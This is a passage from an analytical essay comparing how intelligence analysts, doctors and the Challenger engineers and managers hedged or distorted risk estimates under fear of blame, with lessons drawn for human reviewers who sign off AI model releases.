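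Even in this system, analysts could avoid commitment in two ways. About 16% of their straightforward forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into one. In about a fifth of the forecasts with a number, the outcome was ambiguous, usually because the analyst had described the event too loosely. A developer that required percentages could have the same problem, since "a 3% chance of serious harm" commits its author to very little if nobody has defined serious harm.

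The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their forecasts were less extreme than their knowledge justified, and accuracy improved when the researchers changed 75% to 90% and 10% to zero. The analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers. In Policy Options, Mandel attributed this to the pressure to get important forecasts right. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of analysts free of such pressure. Mandel and Barnes also point out that analysts who cared only about playing safe would have made many forecasts near 50%, and these analysts made few. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later analysis, found underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, so using numbers probably did not cause it.

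Underconfidence about an unlikely event means overstating its probability. If accountability did affect the Canadian analysts, it led them to write 10% for events that almost never happened. The reviewer in section 1, who believed 3% and wrote "low", did the reverse.

Analysts who fear giving numbers may also be wrong about who gets blamed. In a review of Friedman's book *War and Chance*, Heard (2019), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, describes analysts' worry, which they "might never say" aloud, that precise estimates make it easier for policymakers to blame their advisers. Friedman answers that, in past intelligence failures, advisers have been blamed for ignoring uncertainty as often as for being specific about it.

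One of his examples, also in the 2018 study by Friedman and colleagues, is the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement. The invasion failed, and he resented his advisers for not expressing their doubts more clearly. In 1977, the general who wrote the phrase was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

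### How much each reason explains

None of these studies measured how many analysts refuse numbers for each reason, so any ranking of the reasons is a judgment. The worry about false rigour best explains the official rules, since analysts raised it during the DIA's experiment and the National Intelligence Council gave it as a reason thirty years later. The experiments suggest that this worry is mostly mistaken, but analysts may still hold it sincerely. The difficulty of translating judgments into numbers better explains why analysts avoid percentages even when the rules allow them.

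Neither reason fully explains analysts' reluctance to use numbers. Analysts who dislike false precision could use the official ranges, but few do, if the writer in The Cipher Brief is right. Habit or fear may explain that. The evidence for fear comes from insiders (Kent, Barnes and Heard), and fear is the reason analysts would be least willing to admit. It probably contributes to their reluctance without being the main cause.

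Fear of blame could affect AI reviewers more than intelligence analysts, because a reviewer's estimate may reach a court through discovery. Analysts work in secret and answer mainly to managers, commissions and legislators.

### Blame for missed threats and for false alarms

Agencies as well as individuals have reason to be vague. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers argue that US agencies face "accountability ping-pong", in which critics blame them first for one kind of error and then for the opposite one. After September 11, 2001, critics said the agencies had missed a threat by failing to connect the evidence, and after the invasion of Iraq they said the agencies had connected too much and raised a false alarm.

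An agency can respond to criticism by changing how much evidence it requires for a warning, without getting any better at telling countries that are about to collapse from stable ones. In an invented example, an agency watches 100 countries of each kind. When it issues warnings on slight evidence, it catches 90 of the collapses but also raises 40 false alarms. Critics complain about the false alarms, so it demands stronger evidence. It then raises only 10 false alarms but catches only 60 collapses. Critics complain about the 40 missed collapses, and the agency goes back to its first policy.

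Tetlock and Mellers expect this treatment to make an organisation averse to blame and inclined to obscure its record, because a clear record gives critics more to attack. They propose measuring accuracy separately from the choice of which error to avoid, which is easier when analysts give explicit probabilities. If an agency reports a 30% chance of collapse, a president can decide whether that is enough to act on, and the agency is accountable only for its estimate. If the agency writes "we warn of a possible collapse", it has made part of the president's decision and can be blamed for it.

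The two authors doubt that agencies can escape the blame game completely, and they admit that nobody knows how much more accurate the agencies could become. Their argument also concerns institutions that critics can catch in both missed threats and false alarms. But when an AI developer delays a model that was safe, outsiders may never find out that the alarm was false. The people who know about that error and are harmed by it are mostly inside the company, so a reviewer can more easily foresee their complaints.

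### Weather forecasters and the Brier score

Weather forecasters publish percentages every day, and their employers routinely check them against what happened. Tetlock and Mellers list meteorologists among the few professions whose probabilities have proved well calibrated. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain can expect some complaints if it rains, but there is another forecast the next day and no single one matters much.

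The Brier score comes from meteorology. Its simplest form for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). This is half the score used in the previous section. A forecaster who says *f* when the true probability is *p* adds a penalty of (*f* − *p*)² to their expected score.

Suppose that a forecaster says 20% when the true chance of rain is 5%. The mistake adds a penalty of (0.20 − 0.05)², or 0.0225, to the forecaster's expected score. An accurate forecaster would expect a score of 0.0475, so the mistake raises it by almost half. By the previous section's test for telling a real lead from luck, 34 such forecasts would be enough to detect the mistake, and a forecaster who publishes daily makes that many in five weeks.

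If a reviewer says there is a 1% chance of catastrophe when the true chance is 0.1%, the penalty is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The reviewer is wrong by a factor of ten and the weather forecaster by a factor of four, yet the forecaster's penalty is 278 times as large. Squared error depends on the difference between the two probabilities, and the difference between two very small probabilities is always small.

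Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% is the more dangerous mistake, but its expected penalty is the same 0.000081. By the same test, detecting it would take nearly 2,000 releases, even more than in the previous section's example of a 3% risk. Even after a catastrophe, this reviewer's score for that release would barely differ from that of a colleague who gave the right figure, at 0.998 compared with 0.980.

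Friedman and colleagues checked their results with a logarithmic rule, which gives more weight to rare events. It penalises forecasters based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so someone who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Under this rule, the weather forecaster's expected penalty is only about 14 times the reviewer's, instead of 278. But scoring still requires outcomes, and a developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe has almost no evidence about whether the risk of each was 1% or 0.1%. Scoring can therefore discipline someone who makes a rain forecast every day much better than a reviewer who judges the risk of a rare catastrophe.

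## Doctors: prognoses, patient records and fear of lawsuits

Doctors also make forecasts, called prognoses, of how an illness will develop, often with the patient in front of them. A prognosis is the closest thing in medicine to an explicit probability, because events can prove a number like "about three months" wrong. Section 1 proposed comparing what reviewers privately believe with what they write. In 2001 two researchers published a similar comparison between what doctors privately believed and what they would tell the patient.

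### What doctors believe and what they would say

For *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, Lamont and Christakis (2001) telephoned 258 doctors who had just referred cancer patients to one of five hospices in Chicago. They asked for the doctor's best estimate of how long each patient had to live. About 20 questions and two minutes later, they asked what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on an estimate.

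The doctors had an estimate for 300 of the 311 patients with usable answers, or 96.5%. What they would have told those 300 was often different:

| What the doctor would tell the patient | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate the doctor believed | 111 | 37% |
| A longer survival than the doctor believed | 85 | 28% |
| A shorter survival than the doctor believed | 36 | 12% |
| No estimate | 68 | 23% |

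The doctors who changed their estimates did so moderately. Those who exaggerated survival added a median of 31 days, and those who understated it took off a median of 19. Doctors' honest mistakes were larger, since the median patient lived 26 days and the median estimate doctors believed was 75. The median estimate they would have given patients was 90.

The second question was hypothetical, and some doctors may have forgotten their first answer. Lamont and Christakis thought forgetting was unlikely, because so little time had passed and because it would not explain why most of the changes were optimistic.

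Doctors who were less than 50% confident in their own forecast were about three times as likely as other doctors to prefer saying nothing over giving it frankly. This complicates the test in section 1, which treated a reviewer's willingness to give a figure anonymously as a sign that ignorance was not the problem. These doctors gave researchers a figure confidentially but would still have withheld it from the patient, partly because they did not trust it.

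### Blame or kindness

Lamont and Christakis did not ask the doctors to explain the differences, but the direction of the changes is a clue. A family has more to complain about if the patient dies sooner than predicted than if the patient lives longer. Doctors seem to agree. Christakis and Iwashyna (1998), in *Attitude and Self-reported Practice Regarding Prognostication in a National Sample of Internists*, surveyed 1,311 US specialists in internal medicine, of whom 697 replied. Ninety-six percent felt obliged to explain themselves when a patient did unexpectedly badly, compared with 67% when a patient did unexpectedly well.

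A doctor who wanted to avoid blame should therefore understate how long a patient has left. In Chicago, the doctors who would have overstated it outnumbered those who would have understated it by more than two to one. The patients who would have heard an inflated figure were also expected to die sooner. Their doctors' own estimates averaged 81 days, against 117 for patients who would have heard the truth. Kindness and the discomfort of giving bad news both explain this better than fear of blame does.

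The 36 pessimistic answers are more consistent with self-protection. But doctors who had recently sent several patients to hospices were especially likely to give such answers, and they may have learned that they tended to overestimate how long patients would live and corrected for it.

The reasons doctors say nothing, or stay vague, are harder to separate. In the national survey, 90% of doctors thought physicians should avoid being too specific when they make predictions to patients. Fear of blame may be part of the reason, since half expected that patients might lose confidence in them after a wrong prognosis. But it doesn't seem to be the main reason, because 88% expected the same after a wrong diagnosis, and doctors still give specific diagnoses every day.

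Difficulty is a better explanation. Ninety-one percent of the doctors found an accurate prognosis harder than an accurate diagnosis, and 57% said their training in prognosis was inadequate, compared with 7% for diagnosis. The comparison is imperfect because doctors usually need a diagnosis before choosing a treatment but can often avoid giving a prognosis.

The doctors may also have expected more blame than they would have received. About 29% thought colleagues might lose confidence in them after a wrong prognosis, but only 17% said they would probably lose confidence in a colleague for the same mistake, though some no doubt overstated how forgiving they would be.

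When doctors use a word instead of a number, they don't agree on what it means, and "terminal" is as vague as "low" in a risk report. Christakis and Iwashyna asked doctors how many weeks a "terminal" patient should have left, on average. The mean answer was 13.5, but answers ranged from 1 to 75, with clusters near 8 and 24.

Asking doctors for a range can get around some of the difficulty. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked cancer specialists how long 90%, 50% and 10% of patients similar to theirs would live, which gave a worst case, a typical case and a best case for each of 102 patients. The answers were well calibrated, with 10% of the patients dying sooner than the doctor's worst case. An AI developer could ask its reviewers for a similar range.

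### How much defensive medicine there is

Defensive decisions by doctors are known as defensive medicine. Doctors practise it when they order care, refer patients or avoid providing care mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In the best-known survey, David Studdert of Harvard and his colleagues questioned Pennsylvania doctors in May 2003. The doctors came from six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including surgery, obstetrics and radiology. The survey went to 1,333 doctors, according to AuntMinnie's *JAMA study defensive medicine fuels unneeded imaging exams* (2005), and 824 replied.

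Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* gives the response rate as 65%, which presumably excludes some doctors who turned out to be ineligible. Of those who replied, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, mostly by ordering extra tests, procedures and referrals. When they described their most recent defensive act, 43% named a scan the patient did not need. Forty-two percent had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue.

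The 93% may overstate the problem, for several reasons. It counts a doctor who orders one needless scan a month the same as a doctor who orders ten a day. The survey also took place during an insurance crisis. A standard policy for a general surgeon at the state's largest insurer cost $33,684 in 2000 and $72,518 in 2003, according to HealthDay's *Doctors' Legal Woes Changing U.S. Health Care*. Doctors who wanted legal limits on lawsuits had a reason to report that lawsuits were distorting their work. It is also easier to blame lawyers for an unnecessary scan than to admit ordering it out of habit or uncertainty.

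More detailed questions produce smaller figures. ECRI's *Study Highlights Disconnect in Physician Attitudes about Defensive Medicine and Actual Costs* (2014) describes a study in which 36 hospital doctors rated every order they had placed in a day, 4,215 in all, from "not at all" to "completely" defensive. They rated 28% as at least partly defensive, close to the 2.5 decisions in 10 that German public managers reported in section 4. But completely defensive orders made up only 2.9% of costs. Self-protection seems to be a common motive but rarely the only one.

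### What happens when the law changes

Researchers can compare what doctors do under different laws instead of relying on doctors' accounts of their motives. In *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014) studied Texas, Georgia and South Carolina, which had made it much harder to sue over emergency care. Patients there had to prove gross negligence, which is far worse than the ordinary negligence most states require. Doctors ordered about as many scans and admitted about as many patients to hospital as before, although they should have ordered fewer scans if fear of lawsuits had been the reason for them. Charges per visit fell only in Georgia, by 3.6%. Daniel Waxman concluded, in RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce* (2014), that doctors blame unnecessary tests on fear of lawsuits but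 "the story is more complicated".

Complete immunity from lawsuits had a clearer effect. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but their family members can (NBER, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*). In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference, along with hospital closures that moved patients to civilian doctors whom anyone could sue. They estimated that immunity lowered spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, and called the evidence suggestive.

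The two results may differ because the settings do, or because the three states reduced doctors' legal risk without removing it. Doctors may also respond to how much risk they think they face. In a survey covering more than 3,500 doctors and about 29,000 of their patients, advanced scans for headache were most common among the doctors who worried most about lawsuits, at 11.5%, against 8.5% for medium worry and 6.4% for little, according to *Fear of lawsuits linked to MDs' decisions*. But the researchers found no consistent link between scans and how risky the state's laws were, Insurance Journal (2013) reported.

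This weakens another test from section 1, which was to change reviewers' legal protection and see if their written estimates move closer to their private ones. If the estimates didn't move, fear could still explain the gap, because reviewers might not know about the new protection or trust it. Researchers would also have to ask reviewers, before and after the change, how much danger they thought they were in.

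Doctors' fear may also be well founded. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* describes a study in which the internal medicine doctors who spent least on hospital patients had a 1.5% chance of facing a malpractice claim the following year, compared with 0.3% for those who spent most. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but doctors who spend more may also differ in other ways that prevent lawsuits, such as being at the bedside longer.

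### Writing more and saying less

These studies measure the number of scans and the amount spent. A patient's notes are closer to the sign-off record for an AI deployment, because lawyers for either side can use them in court, whereas many of the safety reports that hospitals collect are legally protected.

Fear of lawsuits can make notes longer. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025), ten doctors talked through a drug dose decision with help from an imaginary AI system. The interviewers avoided raising legal risk themselves. One doctor said that documenting a review of a specialist's notes "makes me much more comfortable prescribing the medication." If the patient came to harm, the doctor could use that entry to show that they had been careful, instead of having only their word.

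Another doctor in the same study was "a little concerned about how this data would be used", referring to the imaginary system's record of whether a doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The doctor pictured a lawyer asking which guidelines had justified a rejection and how well the doctor knew them. Three of the ten participants raised similar worries. One participant's phrase, "it's still 100% on me", is also the title of the 2026 study described in section 1, so the two papers probably share interviews and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

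The same fear led the two doctors to opposite conclusions about what to put in writing. The first could add an entry that showed only care, while the second would have to record a judgment that might turn out wrong. An AI reviewer with the same fear might write at length about the tests the team ran and very little about the chance of harm. Someone who measured candour by the length of a safety report would then mistake this report for a candid one.

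Hedging can also make a record longer but less useful. A radiologist who sees nothing wrong on a brain scan may add that a small bleed "cannot be excluded". Whether the reader loses information depends on how selectively the radiologist uses the phrase. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of patients have a bleed and that the phrase appears in 90% of those patients' reports.

- If the phrase also appears in 10% of reports on patients without a bleed, a patient whose report contains it has a 32% chance of a bleed.
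- If it appears in 85% of those reports, the chance is 5.3%, hardly different from before anyone looked at the scan.

The first radiologist softened the wording but still told the emergency doctor something useful. The second told the doctor almost nothing but can point to a written warning whenever a bleed turns up. A radiologist who wanted only self-protection would put the phrase in every report. The equivalent in AI is a reviewer who writes "we cannot rule out serious misuse" about every model. This reviewer's reports would look fine in a study that checked for missing warnings, but a warning given to every model doesn't help an executive choose between releases.

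Doctors also have reasons other than lawsuits to soften their notes. A patient may read them, and a doctor might replace a blunt phrase to avoid frightening or insulting that patient. If notes became gentler after a hospital let patients read them, the change could reflect tact, fear of complaints or an effort to write plainly. To find out whether the gentler notes had lost any information, a researcher would need to check whether another doctor could still work out the same diagnosis and level of risk from them.

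### Overruling a machine that was right

Radiologists increasingly work with AI systems that flag possible abnormalities. *Radiologist burnout*, a review, reports that some hospitals keep the system's findings permanently with the images. It also cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. A stored finding is like a colleague's written warning, because if the radiologist disagrees and the patient is later harmed, the file shows that the system had flagged the problem.

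Michael Bernstein and his colleagues tested how jurors might react. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality and decided whether they were liable. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version:

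| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | One-third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The second and last rows differ by about 25 percentage points. This supports the assumption in section 1 that an executive who overrules a written objection has more to fear than one who never received one. It also applies to staff who dismiss automated alerts, as OpenAI's on-call employees did in June.

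Bernstein suggested that people assume AI is always right, and he found that they were more lenient once they knew its error rates. An approver could write down that an alarm was false in 95 of its last 100 alerts. This would help the approver decide whether to ignore the next alert, and it would give later readers a reason to forgive that decision.

People are also less likely to side with the patient if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 people and the same brain scan, in which the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The second figure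 is close to the 56% for no AI in the earlier experiment, though that experiment had different participants.

The patient's injury was the same in both versions, so the participants were giving some credit for process. AI developers could do the same by having each reviewer record an estimate before reading anyone else's. This would also meet one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful judgment, because reviewers would not know their audience's opinion. However, the mock jurors judged only cases in which the AI was right, and AJMC (2026) noted that nobody knows whether two readings would help when the AI misses the problem.

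Radiologists can avoid the penalty more simply by agreeing with the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". When radiologists agree to protect themselves, patients face anxiety and unnecessary tests. A radiologist who thinks a flag is false but orders a scan anyway is acting defensively and leaves no record of the disagreement, so a later reader would count the case as agreement.

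Disagreeing with AI does not always attract blame. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to imagine judging a lawsuit by a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The 1,202 Americans gave these average ratings:

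| AI's advice | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Rejecting the advice clearly hurt the doctor only when the doctor also departed from standard care. The 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors in the study showed the same pattern. The doctors' responses matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, so the penalty is not limited to untrained jurors.

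Doctors can defend their decisions by citing guidelines that their whole profession accepts. AI reviewers have a weaker defense because each AI developer writes its own framework and revises it often. A reviewer who rejects an alert because the company's rules allow it may be judged less favorably than a doctor who sticks to a standard dose.

All these participants read short summaries and answered alone, without hearing lawyers argue or having to persuade eleven other jurors, so the percentages are poor predictions of verdicts. Actual cases are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, cites a September 2026 opinion article which reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. The review endorses the article's advice that doctors record why they accepted or rejected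 an AI recommendation. Such a record would protect a doctor with good reasons, but one of the doctors in Mansi and Riedl's study was nervous about making that kind of entry.

### How far a doctor's position resembles a reviewer's

Lawsuits are a routine hazard for doctors. In one large set of US insurance records, 7.4% of doctors faced a malpractice claim each year, and 1.6% faced one that led to a payment. Among neurosurgeons, 19.1% faced a claim each year. A doctor can therefore learn from colleagues how lawyers use a patient's notes. AI reviewers have almost no such cases to learn from and may greatly overestimate or underestimate the danger. The headache study suggests that their perception of the danger will influence them more than the law does.

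Doctors also find out how their forecasts turned out, usually within months, yet the Chicago doctors' typical estimate was almost three times their patients' typical survival. Most of them had referred only one patient to the study, and a doctor who rarely makes a forecast and never writes it down has little to learn from. If doctors stay this inaccurate about deaths that do occur, reviewers estimating the risk of a catastrophe they have never seen have good reason to distrust their own numbers.

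Insurance covers most of the financial cost of a lawsuit, but doctors still fear being sued. In the Pennsylvania survey, doctors who lacked confidence in their insurance reported more defensive practice. An AI reviewer has more to fear from dismissal or a damaged reputation, which malpractice insurance does not cover.

The largest difference is that doctors who inflate a prognosis are usually trying to spare a patient they know, while someone reviewing an AI model has no patient to comfort. They might want to spare colleagues who have worked on the model for a year and hope to release it. A reviewer who rates the risk "low" out of sympathy for those colleagues would be doing what many of the Chicago doctors did, but strangers who hadn't asked for reassurance would bear the risk.

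## The Challenger launch: a refused signature and disputed failure probabilities

One evening in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching the shuttle Challenger. Later that evening, NASA asked the company to sign a page recommending the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, then questioned people on both sides of the argument under oath.

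### The evening of January 27

Each booster was a stack of segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing every joint. On some earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past the first ring. The worst leak came in January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, when the rings were at 53°F. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F.

Thiokol's engineers in Utah explained their worries by telephone to NASA staff in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran its booster program, backed him. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a rule on the eve of a launch,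 and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

NASA also asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most opposed to the launch, to quantify his concern. He replied that he could not, because he had no data beyond what he had shown. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls adding that he had been trying to get more since October, and that his general manager then gave him a scolding look. Boisjoly's charts did express probabilities in words, including a "high probability" that the second ring would fail to seal late in ignition. The testimony does not mention anyone asking NASA's managers for the probability that the seals would hold.

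Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, Mason asked the other three executives whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and none of them answered. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four executives voted to recommend the launch.

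Trying to explain why he had changed his mind, Lund later testified that Marshall normally made the company prove its boosters were ready, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". No engineer could have proved that. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out at the hearing that five of the joints did not fail, so a "proof" that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The engineers had evidence that the risk was higher than usual, but NASA was treating the question as a yes-or-no one.

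### McDonald's refusal

When the call resumed, Kilminster read out reasons for launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, one of the Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch, told The Public's Radio in *40 years after Challenger* that he still regrets not telling NASA there was a dissenting view. Hardy then asked for the recommendation in writing.

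Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, expected to have to sign the company's written recommendation to launch and said he would not. He testified that the decision belonged to the engineers who had the data. He also told the NASA staff that he would not want to be the person explaining to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the conditions the boosters were qualified for.

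McDonald was plainly thinking about personal exposure, but his refusal was not accountability aversion, because he didn't hide or soften his judgment. Fear of an inquiry seems to have made him more outspoken. He urged NASA to cancel the launch because of the cold seals, ice on the launch pad and rough seas that would keep ships from recovering the boosters.

Witnesses disagreed about how unusual the refusal was. The Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* reported that McDonald usually signed the consent form, and quoted a senator who said McDonald's superiors had told him to sign. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign and that Kilminster signed all such documents. McDonald swore that nobody had overruled him. He found the request for a signed page abnormal because, in his experience, the company had orally settled questions that arose after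 the formal review.

The document did not record McDonald's refusal. The NASA staff promised to pass on his concerns, and he assumed they would mention all three. They called Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, that night and discussed the recovery ships and the ice. Mulloy did not mention the argument over the seals because he thought it was a matter for his own level of management and that they had resolved it. Aldrich and three other top officials told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

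### The page that Kilminster signed

Kilminster faxed the signed page at about 11:45 p.m. In it he conceded that the rings would be 20°F colder than on the January 1985 flight, that cold rings would be harder and would take longer to seat, and that more gas might get past the first ring. He then called the temperature data "not conclusive", gave reasons for confidence and recommended launching. He included most of the physical concerns but did not mention that the engineers who had raised them still opposed the launch.

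One reason for confidence was that a ring could survive three times the erosion seen on the January 1985 flight. Feynman attacked this "safety factor of three" in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

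| What the page said | What it left out |
|---|---|
| The rings would be 20°F colder than in 1985 | The engineers' charts implied 24 to 26°F, though 20 may just be a round number |
| An "engineering assessment" supported the points about cold | According to Boisjoly, the engineers made no new assessment during the private discussion |
| The rings had a threefold margin against erosion | The designers had not meant them to erode |
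| If the first ring did not seat, the second would | NASA had stopped counting the second ring as a dependable backup about three years earlier |
| Thiokol recommended launching | It had recommended the opposite that evening, and four executives had reversed the advice |

The page carried only Kilminster's name, although four people had made the decision. People who read it could also cite it in their own defense. William Lucas, Marshall's director, learned before the launch that some people at Thiokol had wanted to wait for 53°F. When the commission asked why he had not told his superiors, he answered that he had seen a document "signed by Mr. Kilminster" indicating that the temperature would not matter. Hardy may have asked for a signature to get that protection, or simply to have a clear record of a recommendation that had just changed.

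If Kilminster had mainly feared blame for an accident, he should have refused to sign, as McDonald did. But refusing would have hurt him sooner. According to The Public's Radio, Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year. If, to use invented numbers, he put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and counted the blame as a loss of 100 units, his expected loss from signing would be 0.1 units, less than he would lose by even mildly annoying a customer. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer".

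### What happened to the engineers who testified

NASA's first witnesses barely mentioned the argument. McDonald interrupted a closed hearing on February 10 to tell the commissioners that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. The Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly's own account, describes company lawyers advising witnesses to answer only yes or no. Boisjoly, McDonald and Thompson ignored the advice, and Boisjoly gave the commission a packet of his memos.

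A senior executive then rebuked Boisjoly for airing the company's "dirty laundry", and Thiokol cut him off from NASA and from most of the work on redesigning the joint. He went on sick leave in July 1986, never returned, and later qualified for disability payments of 60% of his salary. Thiokol also sidelined McDonald until members of Congress threatened to end its NASA contracts. The Public's Radio reports that the company then put McDonald in charge of the redesign, but Boisjoly wrote that McDonald only got his old job back and that people who had stayed silent were promoted.

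Most of these details come only from Boisjoly, who had reason to be bitter. If they are accurate, Thiokol punished people mainly for what they gave to outsiders, which resembles the dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI. Six months before the launch, Boisjoly had warned in an internal memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and he describes no punishment for writing it. But he could hand over the memos only because he had written them, so a colleague who watched what followed might have decided to raise the next problem in person rather than in writing.

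### Failure estimates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that if management was right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

To estimate the boosters' risk, the official responsible for safety along the flight path counted failures in earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk of a booster failure on each flight. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".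 Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Feynman made his own estimate for the main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation. Only three of those failures came in the second half of that time, since engineers had fixed many of the early faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance was 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He also took 1 in 500 as the minimum chance of losing a mission, because having three engines raised the risk but the shuttle could survive some failures. Known but unsolved faults would raise it further.

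| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, unknown faults only | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman's appendix does not explain how the other four sources reached their figures. The engine estimates only partly fit the story as people often retell it, in which engineers knew the truth and managers were too far from the hardware to see it. Rocketdyne's engineers built the engines, yet their estimate was about 33 times lower than the Marshall engineers' estimate. The highest estimate came from an outsider. A group's stake in the engine's success may have affected its estimate as much as how closely it worked with the engine, but four estimates are too few to tell.

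The Challenger accident happened on the shuttle program's 25th flight. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, that chance was 0.025%, almost 900 times smaller, so a single accident can discredit a very low estimate.

Feynman suggested that managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and keep its funding, or may have sincerely believed it because they did not talk to their engineers. Neither explanation involves fear of personal blame. Requiring AI reviewers to state risks as percentages may not make them more candid. NASA's managers gave an explicit probability, and it was much more misleading than Boisjoly's remark that the cold was "away from goodness".

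### NASA's reasons for avoiding numbers

According to a popular story, analysts during the Apollo program gave the Moon missions less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's chief supposedly then stopped the agency's work on probabilities, for fear of the damage such figures could do. *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, broadly supports this story. It says that risk analysis gave "unacceptably pessimistic" results, and that NASA dropped it and then designed the shuttle without it.

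That argument was made decades later to explain the shuttle accidents, so it is weak evidence of what anyone was thinking in the 1960s. A NASA document from February 1985, quoted by Feynman, is a better source for the practice itself. It contrasts "numerical probability usage" in uncrewed programs with "engineering judgment" in crewed ones, and attributes the difference to the high success rate of crewed flight. NASA clearly preferred judgment to numbers before Challenger, but there is little documentation that the embarrassing estimate was the reason.

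There was also a good reason to distrust the method. Apollo landed crews on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had really had a 5% chance of success, the chance of doing that well would have been about one in ten million. Even if the story is true, the chief was protecting the program's reputation, not himself.

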